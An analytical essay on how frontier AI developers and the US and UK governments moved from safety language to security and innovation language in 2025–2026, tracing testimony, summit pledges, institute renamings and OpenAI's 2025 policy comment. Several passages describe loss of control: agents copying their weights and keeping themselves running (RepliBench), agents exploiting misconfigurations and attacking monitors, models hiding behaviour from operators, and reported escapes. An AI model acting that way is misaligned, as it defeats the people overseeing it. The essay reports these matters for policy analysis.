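# How AI companies moved from the language of safety to the language of security and innovation after 2024, and whether their safety practices changed

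## How did AI companies talk about risk before 2025?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. They write a great deal about public policy, in testimony to legislatures, comments to government agencies, pledges at summits and the reports that accompany new models. In 2023 and 2024, much of this writing treated AI as something that might do enormous harm. Early in 2025, as the second Trump administration rejected "AI safety" as a theme, much of it turned to national security, American leadership and the freedom to innovate. It is harder to tell whether the companies' conduct also changed. The record of 2023 and 2024 is the baseline for comparing both language and conduct. Since then, governments have renamed institutions, and companies have rewritten several of the documents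 in that record.

### Three vocabularies

Safety vocabulary describes AI itself as a possible source of harm. Its terms are "safety", "alignment" (getting a system to pursue what people intend), "catastrophic" or "existential risk", and "loss of control". The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

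In the language of security, the danger is an adversary or an attack, and the topics include national security, cyber threats, biological weapons, stolen models and foreign influence. In an early example, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to test their models partly to guard against "significant national security threats".

In the vocabulary of innovation, the danger is falling behind or being held back by rules. Its terms include "leadership", "dominance", "opportunity" and "burdensome regulation". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this vocabulary in May 2025 when he told senators that America needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

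These categories overlap. Catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI, can come from misuse or from loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, that is misuse, and a company can easily describe it in terms of either safety or security. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. This is harder to describe in security terms, which usually assume an adversary, because it can happen without one. A company that stopped using safety terms could therefore still write at length about catastrophic misuse, but it would have trouble writing about loss of control.

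### Testimony, a one-sentence statement and a set of pledges

Altman made his first appearance before Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists two other witnesses at the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the New York University professor Gary Marcus. In his written statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, called regulation of AI "essential" and made three requests:

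- Companies working on the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including internal and external tests before release and publication of the results. To secure this, the government should consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities".
- A process open to many kinds of experts and organisations should write the standards and keep them up to date.
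- Governments should work out how to apply licensing globally, and should examine intergovernmental oversight.

In the hearing itself he proposed a new agency, American or global, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023).

Altman's licensing proposal was far-reaching but vague. The licence would have covered developing a model as well as releasing it, so a company might have needed permission before training one. But he did not put a number on the threshold or name a penalty, and the phrase "should consider" did not commit anyone to much.

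The rest of Altman's testimony is more mixed than its reputation, combining the language of safety, security and innovation. He wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and described a landscaper with dyslexia who credited an AI email tool with helping him win a $260,000 contract. He also promised to work with policymakers "to maintain U.S. leadership in key areas of AI", so OpenAI was already talking about American leadership before 2025. He said the company was investing in tests for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security. He reported that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT‑4 before releasing it, that outside experts had probed it for problems, and that the Alignment Research Center had done a preliminary study of whether it could carry out certain actions autonomously.

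The extinction statement appeared two weeks later, on 30 May, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported it the same day. Its single sentence places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The company heads who signed were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman, then of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then of Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed.

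The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, published in May 2023, was easier to sign because it was so short. Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter that March seeking a pause in AI development, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) recalled. The May statement did not call for a pause, and it gave no probability, mechanism or remedy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models. It is very strong evidence of what the signatories were willing to say in public, but almost no evidence of what they were willing to do.

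The White House commitments of July 2023 dealt more directly with company practice. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists eight pledges by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) under the headings of safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts deliberately try to make a model do harm. They would test for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking ability, the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems, bias, and whether models could copy themselves. Self-copying is a loss-of-control concern, and in 2023 it was listed alongside bioweapons and discrimination without special emphasis. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments.

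Under security, the companies pledged to protect unreleased models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, from outside thieves and disloyal staff, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Under trust, they pledged to add watermarks or similar marks to AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, research bias and privacy, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

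The text also limited the pledges. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the companies meant the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI described the commitments as a step towards governance in the United States and abroad, and promised more research on how to assess "potentially dangerous capabilities". Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

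### Bletchley and the two institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

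Governments wrote those words, and no company signed them. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes what the companies contributed. The seven companies that made the July pledges had published safety policies a few days before the summit. Companies at the summit agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models and committed to work with a new British institute on tests before deployment. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and one proposal was that in some circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe. The summit left these ideas for later meetings.

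The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the new UK AI Safety Institute as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances, and it would test models and do research. The US Department of Commerce set up an American counterpart the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the American institute was meant to support the work that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given the department. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support the organisations that coordinate it. In slides published by NIST (2024), its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented a plan to build a government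 capability to test frontier models directly.

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman had described to the Senate, and neither institute served as one. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

AI companies made their most demanding promise of the period at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. They would define thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how they would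 stay below them. If they could not, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK Government's announcement, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, called the commitments a crucial step in "managing the most severe risks of advanced AI".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared these policies and listed their shared components, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment mitigations and conditions for halting deployment. For example, a company may fear that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold at that point and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen protection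 of the weights against theft and add deployment mitigations, such as filters and limits on access, to keep users from accessing the capability. If these safeguards are not ready, the company must not deploy the model.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Altman cited the GPT‑4 System Card of March 2023 throughout his testimony, for what the outside testers had examined and for how often the model refused forbidden requests. In the White House pledges, companies committed to publishing reports of this kind for every significant new release within the pledges' scope, including the results of dangerous-capability tests so far as they could responsibly disclose them. Because a company writes its framework in advance, a reader can compare it with a system card to check whether the company followed its own rules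 for that model. Judgements about a company's practice therefore depend heavily on both documents.

When METR first compared such frameworks, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published detailed ones. The March 2025 edition of its comparison covered nine more. The Seoul promise therefore led companies to publish frameworks, whatever their quality, and they have kept revising them. But its terms gave companies discretion from the start. Each company set its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it explained the change publicly. Companies could withhold details if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

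### Who disagreed, and where innovation already stood

*Statement on AI Extinction*, the forum post that announced the extinction statement, named executives of Microsoft and Google among the signatories, "but notably not Meta". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. Meta also had a commercial stake, since it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Requiring a licence for models above a capability threshold would burden such a developer most, because nobody can recall weights after their release. Participants at Bletchley also debated whether open models posed particular safety risks or promoted innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques.

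But the camps overlapped. Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for open image models, signed the extinction statement. Meta did not, but it joined the White House commitments, published a safety policy before the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments. In 2023 and 2024, Meta differed from its rivals much more in what its people said about extinction than in its pledges.

Other critics doubted the motives behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy, a plausible suspicion because saying a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) called Altman's testimony a "charm offensive" in pursuit of light-handed legislation that would leave AI plenty of room to develop. That reading fits the optimistic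 half of his statement better than his request for licences. A different self-interested motive would better explain the request, since an established company can afford to comply with rules that would drive out a newcomer. The texts do not establish what Altman wanted, but they show that he asked for a constraint that would have bound OpenAI first.

People also disagreed about which harms to put first. At the Bletchley summit, some participants held that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality were an urgent threat, and many wanted governments to tackle present and future risks together. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took a similar position in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems alongside the threat to human existence.

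Innovation was on the agenda well before 2025. The Bletchley countries had recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). American officials used innovation to argue for safety work. When the U.S. Department of Commerce released its institute's strategy in May 2024, it said that "safety fosters innovation". The strategy itself argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

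## What did governments change in their own wording, and which risks does it leave out?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, as the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. Three days later, the Trump administration replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which committed the country "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in the new order only once, in the title of Biden's order. The new order lists no dangers, and the only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

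The order also required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. It gave the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. When companies sent their comments on the planned document to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in March, they had had two months to learn which wording the administration preferred.

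### Vance in Paris

France hosted the third international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. It was called the AI Action Summit, so the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title before any American official spoke there. The United States refused to sign the closing declaration, which called for responsible AI development, and Britain did not sign it either (Fortune, 2025). The British government explained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

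Vice President JD Vance spoke on the summit's second day, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech mainly as an attack on European rules. That is fair, but the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) also contains a good deal about risk. Vance used the word "safety" five times in about fifteen minutes, first to announce that he had not come to talk about it: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He then said that people at conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse".

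Vance then said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that American workers would benefit. His best-known sentence came in a passage on electricity and semiconductors: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. He was talking about how to win a race, not claiming that AI is harmless.

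The passage on incumbents mattered more to the companies. Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often firms that already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, governments ought to ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. The suspicion is reasonable, and Altman's request for licences in his 2023 testimony had already attracted it. But it applies to any safety proposal from a large company, whatever its merits, and the large companies know the most about what their unreleased models can do. A frontier developer that made the same request to this administration would have invited the accusation. Vance also told industry leaders who worried aloud about AI replacing workers that they "really miss the point".

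Vance still spoke of danger in the speech, but he attributed it to adversaries. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". Near the end, he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and tools of liberty in the right ones, then spoke of AI as another thing that people might consider dangerous. The comparison covers misuse and theft but leaves out loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

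He qualified the attack only after this, saying "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". He added "but focus matters", and asked for that focus to be on opportunity. He did not name any concern that should stay or anyone who should look after it. An official who later wanted to work on a safety problem could cite the qualification, but it gave companies very little reason to raise one.

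### Britain renames its institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the dangers the new name is meant to evoke: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and Dario Amodei promised to keep working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment".

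Loss of control does not appear in the release. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalled that the institute had set out to study this risk, along with chemical and biological weapons. *Computing* concluded that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

Two documents of 24 February show that this conclusion went too far. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people using AI models "but from the models themselves", and that the country "cannot afford to ignore them". The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement of the same day, repeats the warning and adds that the institute "will be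 critical to this mission". The British government left loss of control out of its press announcement but put it back ten days later in papers for Parliament.

Ministers also maintained that nothing had really changed. Kyle promised in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, and the ministerial statement describes the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. That may be right about the weapons and hacking work. It is less convincing on bias, because the government would not have needed to announce that the institute would avoid the subject if it had never worked on it. Kyle did write in his letter, however, that his department would handle bias through a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance.

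### What the American institute could no longer ask for

In Washington, the wording changed first for the US AI Safety Institute's outside researchers. They belonged to a consortium whose members had signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST, and in early March 2025 NIST sent them a revised version. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. In it, NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The second half of that phrase comes almost word for word from Executive Order 14179, issued six weeks earlier.

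WIRED's wording supports only the claim that NIST changed a list of the expertise it wanted. A researcher could presumably still study a dangerous model without calling the work "AI safety". Retellings made the change sound like a ban on the three terms. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the terms from their objectives, and B&T reported that it had told scientists to avoid considering them.

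Two other edits removed tasks from the agreement. The new version no longer encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality. NIST also cut the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking where it came from and labelling it as synthetic. That work would have helped the companies keep a pledge they made at the White House in 2023 to mark AI-generated audio and images.

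### The CAISI statement, line by line

For a while it was doubtful that the American institute would survive. Fortune reported in February on feared cuts that could gut it, but noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing. On 3 June Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and uses the word "safety" only in the old institute's name.

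Lutnick's statements about CAISI are hard to reconcile. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". It is unclear which standards had limited anyone, since the old institute had no power to license or forbid models.

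The list of duties is much more precise than the quotation. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would write guidance on the security of AI systems and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Much of this was familiar, as the old institute had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

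The word "demonstrable" was new. An official who wanted to fund work on a hazard would now first have to show that it was real. The words "such as" leave the list open, but all three examples are forms of misuse or attack.

Other duties concerned foreign countries. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. This last duty comes close to covering loss of control, since one of alignment researchers' main fears is a model that hides what it is doing from the people who run it. But Lutnick's description treats hidden behaviour as a problem with adversaries' models and suggests that their developers put it there. It would not cover an American model that learned to hide its behaviour by accident during training.

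CAISI would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work for American dominance of international standards. This is an unusual task for a testing laboratory, and the sharpest break with the old institute. In that institute's 2024 strategy, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, and spoke of writing the rules "in concert with our partners around the world". The strategy presented safety as the route to innovation, while the June 2025 statement presents innovation as needing only protection from regulation.

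### The Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Trump signed an order on "ideological agendas" in AI at a summit in Washington the same day. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which it defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". According to the order, these pose "an existential threat to reliable AI". The government was now using "existential" to describe the effects of a chatbot's politics, whereas two years earlier the word had referred to human extinction.

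The White House also intended to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from Biden-era federal guidelines for AI safety.

The plan gave more attention to loss of control than either Vance or Lutnick had. It called for research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, and its main reason was that the armed forces could not rely on systems that nobody understands. It also recommended that NIST add AI incidents to the existing methods for responding to computer emergencies, which few people would have considered important in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* later noted this recommendation.

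### Which hazards survived

The table sorts six hazards by what the two governments wrote when they renamed their institutes. The US entries draw on NIST's partner agreement of March 2025 and Lutnick's statement of June, and the British entries on the release and the parliamentary papers of February. "Kept" means that a document lists the hazard as part of the institute's work, "dropped" means that a document removes it from that work, and "unnamed" means that none of the documents mention it.

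| Hazard | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Kept, as a "demonstrable" risk | Kept |
| Cyber attack | Kept, as a "demonstrable" risk | Kept |
| Model theft | Unnamed, though guidance on the "security of AI systems" could cover it | Unnamed |
| Loss of control | Unnamed | Unnamed on 14 February, kept on 24 February |
| Bias | Discriminatory bias dropped, "ideological bias" added | Dropped, with the work left to other programmes |
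| Misinformation | Tools for tracing and labelling synthetic content dropped, "malign foreign influence" kept | Unnamed, but "freedom of speech" excluded |

Fortune interpreted the British exclusion of "freedom of speech" as covering AI-fuelled disinformation, which is plausible, but the government did not use the word "disinformation". The omission of model theft probably means little, because Vance had promised to protect American AI from theft and other agencies in both countries deal with espionage.

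The American entry on bias shows why counting deleted words can mislead. The administration remained interested in biased models, but it stopped asking whether a model treats women or black people worse and started asking whether it is "woke". Its approach to misinformation changed similarly, and false claims became CAISI's concern if a foreign adversary might be behind them.

### What the institutes did next

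The British institute kept studying the hazard that the press release announcing its new name had left out. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents can obtain computing power, copy model weights out of a developer's systems and keep themselves running. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping advanced AI under human direction. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and does not limit those risks to security.

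CAISI at first did roughly what Lutnick had described. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their performance, their security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

The government changed its vocabulary again on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers exactly the same systems as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Trump said in the order that it better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,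 or CAISSI. Safety researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and often for one that people might not be able to control.

On 16 October 2026 the renamed centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their central definition. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the rules or safeguards that define their task or keep humans in charge. An action counts as instructed if the operator or "any adversarial source" ordered it. The agencies therefore do not treat an agent's actions as primarily a control incident if an outsider tricked it with a malicious message or someone planted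 a backdoor in the model.

Security agencies define loss of control here in a way that deliberately leaves out the adversary. They treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident. They advise companies to design their controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Companies should also treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor, and shut down affected agents automatically. They should not restart the agents until they have checked that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. If an incident happens during training, they should avoid a repair that teaches the model to hide its behaviour better.

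None of this is binding, and the practices cover incidents in training and evaluation rather than catastrophe. Still, in sixteen months the American centre went from not naming the hazard to writing the government's definition of it. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST presented the work as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incidents. The plan's July 2025 wording had therefore left room for this work, although officials published the practices only after a series of reports about agents escaping their developers' control.

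In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent head. One director had lasted days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, which is a matter of public record, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

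### Lost risks or better focus?

Supporters of the new wording saw it as a correction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called the tone of the earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding" and criticized groups that wanted to slow or pause AI. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". Both mostly made a case about growth, which is no help in deciding what hazards a government laboratory should study.

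A stronger defence of the narrower remit is that security risks are easier to test. An evaluator can ask a model to fix a failed laboratory procedure and compare its answers with an expert's, or check whether it can break into a mock network, and a sceptic can rerun either test. "Safety" had come to cover everything from pandemics to rude chatbots, which is more than a centre with $10 million a year can study. A narrow remit in the administration's own vocabulary may also have been necessary to keep the American institute open.

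But politics explains the American government's choices far better than testability does. Discrimination is among the easiest things to test in a language model, because a tester can change the name or sex of the person in a prompt, run it a thousand times and count the differences. NIST dropped this topic and asked its partners to reduce "ideological bias", which is much harder to define, let alone measure. The British change is easier to defend because Kyle moved the work to other programmes, although they may not get the same access to unreleased models.

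The word "demonstrable" makes the rule a poor fit for loss of control, because the most convincing demonstration that people cannot stop an AI system would be the event that everyone wants to prevent. A strict reading of the rule therefore postpones the work until it is late. Partial tests were already available. Companies had promised in 2023 to check whether their models could copy themselves, and RepliBench came out two months before Lutnick's statement. Britain combined a security label with research on control from the beginning, which suggests that the United States chose to leave control out and that the vocabulary did not require it to.

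Other critics object to the security framing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, read the British renaming as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, where the systems' vulnerability to cyber-attack could threaten national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter invites executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. The best argument for the narrow remit is that other people can check the results when the centre concentrates on what can be tested. Secrecy weakens that argument, because they cannot check reports that the centre no longer publishes.

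## How did OpenAI's wording change?

OpenAI sent its comment on the planned AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 13 March 2025, seven weeks after Trump's executive order and a month after Vance's speech in Paris. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, opened the comment with a quotation from the order, attributed to Trump. He left out one word, so "global AI dominance" became "global dominance". In his first paragraph he quoted Vance's hope that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free".

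In the submission, Lehane described AI development as a race with China. He wrote that American firms were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the Action Plan should make sure American AI "built on democratic principles" won. He called the goal "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from AGI. He named two threats to it, autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy", which fit the language of security and of innovation respectively. He did not name AGI itself as a threat. On its website, OpenAI (2025) described the goal more vaguely, as the freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances".

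Lehane invoked the race with China on subjects far from defence. He described the right to train models on copyrighted work as a matter of national security, and warned that without it "the race for AI is effectively over". He suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for solar arrays, wind farms and reactors that would power AI. He also listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, alongside its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Since every domestic law is easier to enforce against domestic companies, the same argument would count against the licences that Altman requested in 2023, unless other countries adopted them too.

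### The bargain, and the risks OpenAI named

OpenAI's first proposal was a trade in which companies would work with a federal office "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and keep it informed about risks and capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including relief from state regulations "that focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)". Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year, and conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

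"Frontier model security" is a narrow label for SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow protocols against critical harms such as mass-casualty weapons. It would also have required them to keep a way of shutting a model down, which guards against loss of control as much as against theft. The bill's official title began "Safe and Secure Innovation", but Lehane's label mentioned only security. OpenAI had opposed the bill before using this label, in August 2024, when Biden was still president. It also argued then that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

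Lehane did name some serious hazards. He asked for government help with "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models", such as cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also mentioned economic espionage by China and the theft of model weights and chip designs. The harmful AI system he described in most detail was DeepSeek, whose R1 model had impressed the industry in January. He wrote that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and could demand its users' data. DeepSeek's models were also more willing to explain crimes such as identity fraud.

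In all these cases, somebody hostile uses, steals or tampers with the model. Lehane did not mention loss of control, misaligned models, superintelligence or catastrophe. He used the word "safety" three times in fifteen pages, once in the name of the US AI Safety Institute and twice in a single bullet point about foreign regulators and standards bodies. He described countries as "aligned with the CCP" and a world as "aligned to democratic values", but did not write about aligning models.

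The omission stands out because the submission shares its main premise with OpenAI's older, more cautious texts. Lehane told the White House that the time needed to improve a model kept shrinking and that he saw no reason for this to stop soon. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI had treated fast progress near AGI as a danger. It feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. By March 2025, OpenAI was giving the race as the reason to go faster. It could answer that the promise never covered this case because it does not regard a laboratory under the Communist Party's control as value-aligned. But a race with a hostile rival leaves even less time for the safety precautions that OpenAI had worried about in the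 Charter.

Lehane's letter did not mention loss of control, a problem OpenAI had described in public for years. The omission is poor evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believed, because lobbyists leave out what their readers don't want to hear. But it meant that OpenAI did not use the request for comment to ask the government for help with the problem. The promise to "stay informed about AI risks" was broad enough to include loss of control if an official asked about it.

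### The "front door"

Lehane proposed that the Commerce Department oversee the new partnership, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and that the office serve as AI companies' single "front door" to the federal government. Less than three months later, Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new list of duties.

| Subject | Lehane's submission, March 2025 | Lutnick's CAISI statement, June 2025 |
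|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce Department, perhaps a "reimagined" US AISI | Commerce Department, the renamed US AISI |
| Contact with companies | One "front door" to the government | Industry's main point of contact for testing |
| Terms | Voluntary partnership | Voluntary agreements and standards |
| Hazards | National security risks such as cyber and CBRN | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber, biological and chemical |
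| Foreign models | Compare them with American ones and look for back doors or malign influence | Compare them with American ones and look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour |
| Foreign rules | Encourage regulators abroad to be "pro-growth" | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation |
| State laws | Relief for companies that take part | Not mentioned |

The match is close, particularly on foreign models, but it does not prove that OpenAI influenced the design. The old institute already worked through voluntary agreements, Trump's order had already set the aims, and DeepSeek's success had made inspecting Chinese models an obvious task. Two people starting from those facts could have written similar lists independently. Showing influence would require a draft, a record of a meeting, or an official's recollection. Lutnick's list also leaves out relief from state laws, which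 OpenAI wanted most, although an agency could not have granted it.

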